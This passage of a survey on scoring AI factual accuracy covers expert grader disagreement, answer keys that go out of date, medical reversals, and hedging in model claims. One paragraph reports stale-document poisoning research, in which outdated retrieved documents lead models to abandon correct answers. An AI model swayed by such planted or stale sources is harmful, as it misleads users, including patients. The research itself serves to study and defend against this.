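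Borgohain and Mariathas examined what the disagreement depended on. Medical specialty made little difference. The disagreement rate was 20.8 per cent for family medicine and 24.1 per cent for emergency medicine, and no two of the 26 specialties differed reliably. The criterion explained only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. A few unusually strict or lenient physicians did not explain the disagreement either, since removing their votes hardly changed the rate.

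They also report that 82 per cent of the variation in verdicts was specific to the case. Their model does not separate disagreement from real differences in quality, so this figure does not show how much of the variation was disagreement. If every physician passed one answer and failed another, that variation would also count as case-specific.

Their most useful result compares two kinds of uncertainty. A separate group of physicians had labelled some questions as missing information that the user could have supplied, and others as uncertain only because medicine has no clear answer. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 per cent of cases where information was missing. They disagreed in 13.4 per cent of cases where medicine had no clear answer, almost the same as the 13.2 per cent for questions with no uncertainty.

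The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not whether a medical claim was true, so their verdicts don't show that physicians agree on open medical questions. Two physicians who prefer different treatments can agree that an answer describes the uncertainty well. The criteria about hedging had the lowest disagreement of any group, 19.2 per cent. This is encouraging for the confidence standard, because it suggests that experts can agree on whether an answer handles an open question properly even if they would answer it differently. Missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

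Some of the disagreement may come from physicians who would not repeat their own verdicts. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite work by S. L. Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed as atypical. The pathologists repeated the diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

Other medical benchmarks report much better agreement. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), two physicians reached an F1 of 0.89 with each other, where 1 is perfect. The comparable figure across HealthBench's themes ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. Two physicians recruited for one study may think more alike than 186 do.

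### Lawyers grading legal answers

Nagl (2026) reviews decades of research on legal graders in *SoK*, a survey of how people and AI systems grade legal writing. Seventeen American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide in 1968. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean that all differences in grades came from the essays rather than the graders. The average of all 17 grades had a reliability of 0.96.

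A standard formula connects the two figures. If one grader has reliability R, the average of k graders has reliability kR/(1 + (k − 1)R). With R = 0.58, averaging the grades of seven professors would give a reliability of about 0.91. Averaging tolerates disagreement better than majority voting does on a claim that splits experts 60/40, because a grade can fall between two opinions, while a true-or-false verdict has to match one of them.

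German examiners show a similar spread. Nagl describes a mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script, using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Rubrics, which are detailed scoring guides written for a particular task, increase agreement, but graders still differ in severity and in how they interpret the same criterion.

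German law also bars examiners from marking a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently with weighty reasons, even if it departs from the model solution. A weakly argued solution can still earn fewer points. The same rule should apply to an AI system that takes a defensible position on an unsettled legal question, but an automatic grader with one reference answer may well mark that position wrong. Nagl found no study that had tested automatic graders on defensible alternatives.

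How much lawyers agree also depends on what the evaluator asks them. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model produce work at three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a contract clause. Practising attorneys scored some of the work with rubrics and compared other pieces in pairs. Averaged by task, the comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while the rubric scores had one of 0.15. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the rubric scoring.

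In individual comparisons, the work intended to be better won just 67 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent with rubrics, so much of the advantage appeared only after several attorneys' verdicts were combined. Comparisons also can't replace factual verdicts, because an attorney can say which of two memos is better even when both misstate the law.

### Separating carelessness from dissent

A table of verdicts doesn't show whether an expert rejected the majority view or clicked the wrong button. The difference matters for the error floor because better procedures can remove careless mistakes but not real dissent.

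One way to tell them apart is to ask people the same question twice. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) built a correction on this idea in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. It works as follows when there are two possible verdicts:

1. Repeat some questions and record r, the rate at which people contradict themselves.
2. Calculate f, the chance that a verdict differs from the one the person would usually give. People contradict themselves when exactly one of their two verdicts is unusual, so r = 2f(1 − f) and f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.
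3. Correct the observed split. If a share p gave the majority verdict, the share who really hold it is about (p − f)/(1 − 2f), up to a maximum of 1.
4. Score the system against the corrected split instead of a single majority label.

In a large set of online comments rated as toxic or not, people who rated the same comment twice contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time when raters were closely divided on it. That makes f about 17.6 per cent, and correcting for it turns a 60/40 split into roughly 65/35. If experts were this inconsistent on the divided claims in field B, and every dissent on its 98/2 claims were a slip, the field's error floor would fall from 21 to about 17 per cent.

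Gordon and colleagues calculated the best score that any system could reach after the correction. It was 99.7 per cent for identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, 91.1 per cent for recognising objects in images, and only 62.6 per cent for judging the credibility of articles about climate. The people who rated the climate articles were freelance workers, not climate scientists, so the last figure doesn't show that the science is contested.

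The method detects only inconsistency, so someone who misunderstands a claim in the same way both times counts as a dissenter, and an expert who changes their mind after reading a new paper counts as careless. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) instead built *NUTMEG*, a statistical model that uses information about raters' backgrounds. It treats disagreement between groups as real and tries to filter out the rest. It recovered the right answers better than older methods, but on artificial data, where those answers were known. It would have difficulty distinguishing a lone expert with an unusual but well-founded view from a careless one.

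The cultural consensus model, an older method, tests whether a group's verdicts fit a single answer key. A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced it in 1986 to help anthropologists learn what a community believes without knowing the answers in advance. The model assumes that people who know an answer give it and the rest guess. Under that assumption, two people who know a lot will often agree, so researchers can estimate how much people know from how often they agree.

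Suppose three experts independently answer many true-or-false questions on one topic. Anna and Ben agree on 86 per cent, Anna and Carla on 81.5 per cent, and Ben and Carla on 78 per cent. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 removes lucky matches and gives 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Each of these figures should be the product of the shares of answers that the two experts know, and the only solution is that Anna knows 90 per cent, Ben 80 per cent and Carla 70 per cent. The model then gives Anna's answers the most weight in estimating the answer key.

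With more people, the analyst can use factor analysis to check whether one shared key explains the pattern. It measures how much of the agreement a single key accounts for and how much is left for a second. A common rule requires the first factor to be at least three times as strong as the second, though some later work suggests a stricter ratio. Nobody's estimated knowledge should be negative, either. If the experts belong to two camps with opposing answers, the data fail these checks, and an evaluator should not fit a single key to their answers. Newer versions of the model can estimate a separate key for each camp.

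The model needs far more data than SciFactCheck had. Romney, Weller and Batchelder calculated that if people know only half the answers on average, it takes about 29 of them to classify 95 per cent of the questions correctly with high confidence. The test also applies to a set of questions as a whole, so it can miss one disputed claim among many settled ones. And a group that shares a mistake will pass easily, because the model estimates what people believe, not whether they are right.

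### Whether disagreement is noise or information

Many evaluators treat disagreement as noise around a correct label and use majority votes to remove it. In their 2015 article "Truth Is a Lie", Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against this practice because disagreement often comes from ambiguous material, vague instructions or differences between annotators, and a single label discards this information. In 2022 Barbara Plank proposed the name "human label variation" for such differences, to avoid implying that one side must be mistaken. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) argued that majority votes override minority groups, and suggested that developers choose explicitly whose verdicts a system should follow.

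Much of this argument grew out of tasks such as rating whether a comment is offensive, where people's reactions are part of what the evaluator wants to measure. It extends less obviously to facts, because a claim about superconductors isn't 60 per cent true when 40 per cent of physicists reject it. But disagreement also appears in tasks that look objective. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research, gives the example of labelling words as nouns or verbs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats every label as a measurement that depends on the item, the person and the circumstances, which allows for both error and real differences of opinion.

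For factual claims, the best position is between the two. Disagreement among experts doesn't change what is true, so Aroyo and Welty's title goes too far here. But evaluators can use the disagreement to judge how safely a single verdict can serve as the answer key, and a majority vote discards that information. If evaluators keep the individual verdicts, anyone who wants the majority label can still calculate it.

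### Reading a score against the floor

The part of a system's failure rate that exceeds the error floor may not come from factual errors. Suppose a system fails 25 per cent of its checks in field B, where the floor is 21 per cent. The extra 4 points could mean that it took the minority side on 20 of every 100 claims, all of them split 60/40, since doing so raises the chance of failure on each claim from 40 to 60 per cent. They could also mean that it contradicted nearly every expert on about four of every 100 claims, since taking the minority side on a 98/2 claim raises the chance of failure from 2 to 98 per cent. Only in the second case has the system clearly made factual errors by the consensus standard.

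Evaluators can tell these systems apart by reporting failures separately for near-unanimous and divided claims, but sorting the claims takes more than two experts per claim. When experts split 60/40 on a claim, two chosen at random will agree 52 per cent of the time, so about half of such claims would look settled. Adding experts only when the first two disagree would not fix this, because nobody would re-examine the claims on which the first two happened to agree.

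Five experts separate contested claims from settled ones much better than a smaller panel does. They are unanimous on only 9 per cent of claims that split the field 60/40, and on 90 per cent of claims that split it 98/2. An evaluator who can't collect five verdicts on every claim can collect them for a random sample and use it to estimate how much of the field is divided. The experts should also be able to answer "too vague to check", and should judge a few claims twice. Otherwise unclear wording and carelessness will look like disagreement about the facts.

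## Checking claims where the consensus changes

Even a unanimous verdict from five experts can go out of date. If the experts later change their minds and the evaluator revises the answer key, an answer that was correct when the model gave it will count as an error. If the evaluator never revises the key, a model that gives the experts' new answer will be marked wrong.

This happens even with simple facts. SelfAware, a set of test questions from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for outdated answers in five popular benchmarks. They selected the questions whose answers can change and searched the web for the current ones. Between 24 and 64 per cent of the answers in the keys to these questions were out of date. When eight models answered the questions,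 8 to 24 per cent of their answers, depending on the model and the benchmark, matched the current fact but not the key.

These figures may be somewhat too high, because annotators found about 10 per cent of the retrieved answers faulty. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five benchmarks, but it had also extracted the current answers from the search results, so Jiang and colleagues were partly comparing it with itself.

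A change in expert consensus is harder to date than a change in population, since nobody announces when most doctors have stopped believing something. Law can be an exception. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies, and any answer-key entry that relied on it became outdated that day.

### How quickly medical conclusions change

The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers combine the available studies on a question into systematic reviews and update them. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) tracked 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 for signs that they needed updating, such as new evidence of harm or a change of at least 50 per cent in the size of a main effect. A sign appeared within 5.5 years for half of the reviews, within two years for 23 per cent, and by the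 time of publication for 7 per cent.

Signs that a review was out of date appeared about 2.2 times as fast when the studies in the original review had given inconsistent results, and 2.7 times as fast for cardiovascular topics. Answer keys therefore probably go out of date fastest where the evidence is already mixed. Outdated keys add to the failures that expert disagreement causes, and the model isn't responsible for either kind.

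A review can need updating without being wrong. Updates to systematic reviews by the organisation Cochrane rarely change the conclusion, by a strict definition of change. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* reports a changed conclusion in only eight of 204 updated reviews, although 111 of them had no new trials to add to the main analysis. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* puts the usual share of updates that change results and conclusions at 3 to 9 per cent.

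In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) got a much higher figure by sorting Cochrane's conclusions into "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, 512 had changed verdict. The 1,535 questions had 2,844 updates in total, so at least 18 per cent of updates changed the verdict. Many changes were from "not enough information" to a definite answer, which a stricter count might ignore. The higher figure matters more for an answer key, because any change of verdict can change a model's score.

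Trials can also overturn practices that doctors widely accept. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading journal. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 found it no better than a lesser treatment and 138 reaffirmed it. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals in 3,017 trials. About 1,640 of those trials tested an established practice, and roughly 24 per cent of these reversed it. Figures in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* put the equivalent share in cancer journals at about 13 per cent.

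This doesn't mean that a quarter of accepted medicine is wrong. Researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, leading journals may prefer surprising results, and systematic reviews had confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals. But the reversals show that an answer key can go out of date even if it excludes disputed claims. National guidelines once recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, and someone writing an answer key in 2008 could easily have treated that recommendation as settled. In a 2009 trial, about 10 per cent of patients developed clots whether or not they wore thigh-length stockings, and those who wore them had more side effects.

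### Whether models repeat outdated conclusions

Vladika and colleagues tested eight models, without giving them any sources, on the 512 questions whose verdicts had changed. The models gave the outdated verdict on 32 to 41 per cent of them. One question, for example, was whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. Cochrane called for better studies in its 2011 review, then concluded in its 2019 update that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

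This is weaker evidence that models memorise old conclusions than it seems, because a model guessing at random among the three possible verdicts would have picked the outdated one about 33 per cent of the time. The models' explanations are better evidence, because they often cited reviews that were a decade old. Older reviews also appeared more often in the training data of OLMo 2, the only one of the eight models with fully open data.

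Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between two versions of a medical guideline. Each question offered the current answer, the outdated answer, two other plausible but wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current answer 71 per cent of the time, the outdated answer 15 per cent, and one of the other two wrong answers 3 per cent. When it chose a wrong recommendation, it was therefore usually the outdated one, whereas random mistakes would have fallen on the other two twice as often as on the outdated one.

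When Guan and colleagues asked about the older guideline and named its year, the models' accuracy fell to between 25 and 54 per cent of its level for current guidelines. In another test they varied the year in the question from 2000 to 2026, and GPT-5 switched its answers at the right point for fewer than 4 per cent of the guideline changes. An evaluator who needs to know what experts believed in 2015 should check documents from 2015 rather than rely on a model.

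### Giving the model newer evidence

Search tools had mixed results as a remedy. One set of tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 points, and another lowered it by 3.2. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the model found the right guideline but still answered wrongly, apparently because other search results conflicted with it.

A search can also return an old document without marking it as old. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They gave models an outdated document on questions the models had answered correctly without help. Llama switched to a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time and Qwen 37 per cent. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66 and 75 per cent. In a separate stress test, a single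 outdated document led GPT-5.5 to abandon 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. The dates alone made little difference. But when the prompt also stated when the document had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in at least 47. An automatic checker that reads old sources probably has the same weakness, so an answer key should include each entry's expiry date as well as the date it was written.

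A model may apply only part of a guideline change even when it is given the updated guideline. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98 per cent of cases and gave a clinically correct recommendation in 92 per cent, but included every relevant part of the revision in only 78 per cent. An answer key that required every part would mark 22 per cent of its answers wrong, although only about 8 per cent were clinically wrong.

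GPT-5 graded the answers to produce these figures. Two clinicians who checked 300 answers from a smaller model were slightly stricter. They found the full revision in 52 per cent of the answers, while GPT-5 found it in 57 per cent. The smaller model was more likely to keep outdated content when a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7 per cent) than when it had added a new one (3 per cent).

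### Agents that check the current consensus

AI agents that search the literature could help evaluators keep their answer keys current. Ai and colleagues tested how well such agents work out the consensus on 718 claims. The study's key marks 403 of them as supported and 315 as refuted. Agents could also answer "uncertain", but that answer never matched because the key marks no claims as uncertain.

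Their own agent, ProClaim, extracts relevant facts from each paper, labels each by whether it supports the claim, and stores them in a file. It searches until a separate program judges the evidence sufficient or the agent reaches a limit. ProClaim matched the key on 73 per cent of claims, compared with 68 per cent for both Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose agents with the same search tools. The stored facts seem to help. In a smaller test on the same papers, a model matched the key 77 per cent of the time when it read the facts, 70 per cent when it read the full texts and 65 per cent when it read only the abstracts.

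The gap was widest for 85 claims about nuclear physics, where ProClaim matched the key on 52 per cent and Claude Code on 22 per cent. Claude Code scored lower mostly because it answered "uncertain" more often, on 65 per cent of these claims compared with ProClaim's 36 per cent. Each gave a wrong verdict on only 12 or 13 per cent.

Some of that caution could be right, because the nuclear claims come from the NUBASE2020 database. If physicists reopened a question in 2024, an agent that read their papers and answered "uncertain" would be marked wrong. Ai and colleagues don't measure how many of their claims are out of date in this way.

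The biology databases, which are newer, show that a revised answer key doesn't always mean a change in consensus. The key marks 121 claims about how cells communicate as refuted because curators accepted them in 2020 and rejected them in 2025. Some of the rejected entries relied on retracted papers, and others had the direction of the interaction backwards. A model that rejected a backwards claim in 2021 would have been right, even though the database still listed the claim as accepted.

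### The drinking claim at three dates

The consensus on whether moderate drinking protects the heart has changed several times. Many studies found less heart disease among moderate drinkers than among non-drinkers, and the US government accepted this link for some people in its 1995 dietary guidelines. Critics replied that many non-drinkers had given up alcohol because they were already ill, and that moderate drinkers tend to be richer and healthier in other ways. Genetic studies, which are less vulnerable to these problems, later found little sign of protection. In January 2022 the World Heart Federation, an umbrella body for heart organisations, rejected the idea that alcohol is good for the heart.

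The debate continued in December 2024, when a committee of the US National Academies concluded with moderate certainty that moderate drinkers are less likely to die of cardiovascular disease than people who never drink. The committee was describing an association, so alcohol may or may not be the cause of the lower risk.

| Date of the key | Likely verdict on the claim | What a model should have said |
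|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Supported | Moderate drinkers seem to have less heart disease, but nobody has proved that alcohol is the reason. |
| January 2022 | Contradicted | Older studies suggested a benefit, but other differences between drinkers and non-drinkers may explain it. Don't start drinking for your heart. |
| December 2024 | Undecided | Many studies still find fewer deaths from heart disease among moderate drinkers, but experts disagree about whether alcohol is the reason. |

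The first two verdicts are debatable. The 1995 guidelines mentioned only a lower risk, so a strict checker would have failed the claim of protection even then. The 2022 verdict depends on the key writer having followed the Federation, and a writer who surveyed cardiologists might have chosen "undecided". But the answer recommended for 1995 would have been acceptable at all three dates, because it gives the studies' findings without asserting a cause.

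### Finding out what is behind

When a model's answer conflicts with the answer key, the evaluator should look up what experts believed on the date of the answer. If experts agreed with one of the two, the other was out of date. If they were moving from one view to another, the evaluator can't safely say that either was out of date.

When an AI's claim conflicts with the source used to check it, either one may be out of date. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a European urology guideline that recommended considering the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan in 2024. The 2025 edition dropped the recommendation after the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer, which affects the lining of the urinary tract.

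| Situation | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is behind | In 2026 it presents the drug as a current recommendation of the guideline | Factual error |
| The key is behind | A key from 2024 fails a model that reports the drug's removal | Error in the key; pass the model |
| The field is changing | In late 2024 a model states flatly that moderate drinking protects the heart | Overclaim; pass an answer that describes the disagreement |

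A model without search has no information about changes that came after its training. An outdated answer is still an error by the consensus standard and could still harm a patient, but the developer should fix it by supplying current sources, because more training on the same old texts won't help.

A change in consensus is hardest to recognise while it is happening. One new trial may start a reversal or turn out to be a fluke, but someone writing an answer key who waits for every textbook to agree will be years late. Until specialists or a new review settle the question, the safest course is to mark the entry "undecided" and score whether the model describes the evidence fairly.

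### Dating the key and re-scoring old answers

The rate at which a field changes can determine how often to recheck its entries. If entries go out of date at a constant rate and half do so within m years, the time until a share x is out of date is

t = m × log₂(1/(1 − x))

Shojania and colleagues found a median of 5.5 years before a review needed updating. At that rate, an evaluator who will tolerate 10 per cent of entries being out of date should recheck them after about ten months. This calculation assumes that reviews go out of date at a constant rate, which fits their data fairly well. It predicts that 22 per cent of reviews would need updating within two years, and the actual figure was 23 per cent. For areas where research is published quickly, *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a median of just under three years, which shortens the interval to about five months. For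 a cardiovascular claim such as the one about drinking, the interval would be about four months. These intervals are cautious, because most reviews that need updating keep their conclusions.

1. Date each entry by its evidence. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found a median of eight months between a review's last search for studies and its publication, so the publication date makes a review look newer than it is.
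2. Put the date in the question, and test whether the checker uses it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), which ties the labels of 1,913 Japanese claims to a fixed date, found that only some of six models responded to the stated date.
3. Give each entry an expiry date based on its field's rate of change. Recheck it sooner if a court overturns a precedent, a journal retracts a key paper or a new guideline comes out.
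4. When a verdict changes, keep the old one with its start and end dates, and record whether the experts changed their minds or the key was wrong all along.
5. Re-score every stored answer to the affected questions, including those that passed. Suppose a model passed 160 of 200 claims, or 80 per cent. After a revision, 12 of its 40 failures match the new key, but six of its passes no longer do. Re-scoring only the failures would raise its score to 86 per cent, while re-scoring everything gives 83 per cent.
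6. Report that score alongside one based on what experts believed when the model answered. A model shouldn't lose credit in the historical score because a trial later overturned the consensus, but nobody should reuse its old answer either.

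## Checking hedged claims and conflicting sources

An evaluator has to check a model's hedges as well as its facts to judge whether the model describes uncertain evidence fairly. Most checks test only whether a source supports a claim, but the same source can support one wording of a finding and not another.

### One finding at four strengths

Suppose researchers test a drug on 1,000 adults who often get chest infections. Over six months, 150 of the 500 people taking the drug get another infection, compared with 250 of the 500 taking a placebo. A model could describe this result in at least four ways. In the table, a lenient check passes any claim that agrees with the direction of the evidence, and a strict check passes a claim only if the evidence justifies every word.

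| Claim | Lenient check | Strict check | Strength, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug may reduce chest infections in some patients. | supported | supported | too weak |
| In one trial, the drug reduced chest infections in adults who often had them. | supported | supported | right |
| The drug reduces chest infections. | supported | unsupported | too strong |
| The drug prevents chest infections. | supported | unsupported | too strong |

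The third claim doesn't limit who it applies to, although the trial included no children and nobody who rarely gets infections. The fourth is worse, because 150 people on the drug got infections anyway. The lenient check misses both problems. Neither check penalises the first claim, even though it leaves out most of what the trial found.

The first claim would be hard to refute even if the trial had failed. If both groups had had the same number of infections, the drug might still have helped some patients and harmed others. Evaluators also can't assume that models hedge where they are likely to be wrong, since confident wording was unrelated to accuracy in SciFactCheck.

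The two hedges in the first claim also work differently. *Intuition-Talk*, an article about appeals to intuition in philosophy, separates "shields", which weaken the commitment to a claim, from "approximators", which make its content less precise. "May" is a shield, while "in some patients" is closer to an approximator. A checker that looks only for words like "may" and "might" will miss the second hedge.

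### How splitting removes hedges

Checks that split an answer into small claims can lose a hedge before they compare those claims with the evidence. The second claim in the table might become "there was one trial", "the drug reduced chest infections" and "the patients were adults". A strict check could then fail the middle claim for a generalisation that the model never made.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes a trade-off in splitting claims for checking. One of its examples is the statement that, as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. If a splitter separates the number from the date and the exclusion, a checker may compare it with the wrong figure. If everything stays together, as in the method by Song and colleagues, the whole claim fails when the year is wrong. TriQua attaches the date and the exclusion to the core claim as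 qualifiers, searches for evidence on the full statement, and then scores each part. If only the year were wrong, the statement about France would score two out of three.

TriQua's scores for 157 AI-written biographies differed from human annotators' scores by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for the method by Song and colleagues. The improvement is small, and biographies hardly test hedging because they consist mostly of names, dates and events. TriQua's qualifiers cover details such as time, place, cause and origin, so an evaluator would have to add one for certainty.

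Other splitters have the same gap. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) presents one that repairs its own mistakes. Its rules check that each claim makes a single assertion, that the split preserves names, dates and numbers, and that no claim appears twice, but a claim could lose the word "may" and still pass all three checks.

### How much researchers hedge

Losing hedges affects some fields more than others. *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) counted hedges in 56 research articles from eight disciplines. The rate per 1,000 words was 20.0 in marketing, 18.5 in philosophy, 18.0 in applied linguistics, 13.6 in biology, 13.3 in sociology, 9.6 in both physics and mechanical engineering, and 8.2 in electrical engineering. Philosophy papers had almost four times as many hedges as physics papers, partly because they were longer, and about twice as many per word.

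These hedging rates are a poor measure of contestedness. Researchers hedge to be precise, but Hyland points out that they also do it to protect their reputations and to be polite to colleagues. A philosopher who writes "I believe" may have no doubts. Sociologists hedged no more than biologists, although Lamers and colleagues found more signs of disagreement in the social sciences than in biomedicine.

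In three disciplines that Hyland compared, hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in textbooks. So a model that repeats an unhedged claim from a textbook could look overconfident to a checker that relies on research articles.

Whether scientists hedge less than they used to depends on which papers you examine. *Change of attitude?* (Hyland and Jiang, 2016) searched 360 papers from leading journals in four disciplines.

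| Discipline | Hedges per 10,000 words, 1965 | Hedges per 10,000 words, 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied linguistics | 201.1 | 128.6 | −36% |
| Sociology | 187.8 | 148.7 | −21% |
| Biology | 130.2 | 148.4 | +14% |
| Electrical engineering | 117.5 | 126.4 | +8% |

In 1965, applied linguists hedged about 70 per cent more than electrical engineers. By 2015, the two groups hedged almost equally, so the differences in Hyland's earlier study may be out of date.

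Other studies found clearer declines in hedging. *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing* (Yao, Wei and Wang, 2023) examined 25 years of articles in the journal *Science*. According to a news report quoted in Behind the Black's *Scientists increasingly put politics over uncertainty in their research papers*, the rate fell from 115.8 hedges per 10,000 words in 1997 to 67.4 in 2021. Bas's *Scientific writing in health and medicine is more direct and attention-grabbing* describes a study of nearly 21 million abstracts. Almost one word in 100 was a hedge in the 1950s, and Pesquisa FAPESP, the magazine that published the article, reports that the rate has since nearly halved.

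*SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8 per cent after language models came into use. The models may be deleting hedges when researchers use them to polish their prose, though a before-and-after comparison can't prove this.

Fewer hedges don't always mean bolder writing. *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing* reports that words expressing certainty also became rarer over 60 years, by 45 per cent in history and 38 per cent in education. On balance, abstracts and articles in *Science* seem to hedge less than before, but the evidence doesn't support the same conclusion about research papers in general.

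Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, the claims were weakest in the discussion section and usually stronger in the abstract, which is a problem for checkers that read only abstracts. Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones, because the aim was to learn how a model would read the papers.

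A model can also copy a paper's wording exactly and still overclaim, because the paper may overstate its findings. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which scores how far claims in papers exceed their evidence, links overstatement to words such as "will", "fully" and "completely". Verbs such as "show" and "demonstrate" became slightly less common as overstatement increased. An evaluator should therefore compare a claim's strength with the underlying evidence and treat the paper's wording only as a clue.

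### When models overgeneralise research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether models preserve the limits on a finding when they summarise it. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of the following:

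- described a whole category without a quantifier, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained such a conclusion. For the last column, the researchers told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
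|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy worsened the results for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, but the newest one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced generalised conclusions in 40 summaries, twice as many as the originals contained.

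Human experts did better than the models when Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of the same full articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for specialists writing for other doctors. University press officers might have done worse than the specialists, since they have more reason to exaggerate.

Some of the changes were serious. One trial found that weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the dose and the 26-week period. Other changes were trivial, such as when DeepSeek's summary replaced "was associated" with "is associated".

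Both count as overgeneralisations because Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the wording of the originals and did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claim. The figure of 65 for ChatGPT-4o therefore shows that the model often removed limits the researchers had chosen to include, but it is not an error rate.

In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate conclusions from psychology and medicine. They did not repeat the summary test. On a five-point scale of how widely a conclusion applies, biomedical researchers rated the conclusions about 0.5 points lower than laypeople did, while ChatGPT-5 rated them about 0.25 points higher than laypeople and DeepSeek about 0.5 points higher.

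Participants also chose the best wording for a typical result. Of the people, 64 per cent preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6 per cent preferred "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged version 52 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek's choices mostly matched the people's. These choices suggest why some models drop hedges, but they don't show how often newer models do so.

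People also disliked "might". One objected that a researcher "doesn't need any study at all to say that". The preference for "this study suggests" shows that readers can want claims that are cautious but not vague.

### Verdicts for conflicting evidence

Sometimes a model should hedge because its sources contradict one another, but a check with only two verdicts can't record the contradiction. Suppose seven documents support the claim that moderate drinking protects the heart and three contradict it. A true/false check that accepts any supporting document passes the claim, and would also pass its opposite. A check that requires all the documents to agree fails both. The AVeriTeC scheme gives both the verdict "conflicting evidence", which records the disagreement but not the seven-to-three split.

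Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a measure that keeps the balance. It compares each claim with every document separately and reports two figures: the share of claims that have documents on both sides, and the average of

D⁻/(D⁺ + D⁻)

where D⁺ is the number of documents that support a claim and D⁻ the number that contradict it. For the drinking claim this is 3/10, or 0.3. In one of their examples, an answer makes six claims, each with at least one supporting document, so a check like FActScore would give it 100 per cent. Four of the six also have documents against them.

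The formula gives every document equal weight. A careful review of 50 studies counts no more than a blog post, and ten websites that copy the same press release count ten times. An evaluator should at least remove duplicates and group documents by the quality of their evidence before counting.

### Tests with sources that disagree

In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) studied disagreement between whole sources. Their system searches Wikipedia, Google and the biomedical research database PubMed for evidence on a claim and on its negation. A model then judges the claim from each source, and its confidence in each verdict shows where the sources diverge.

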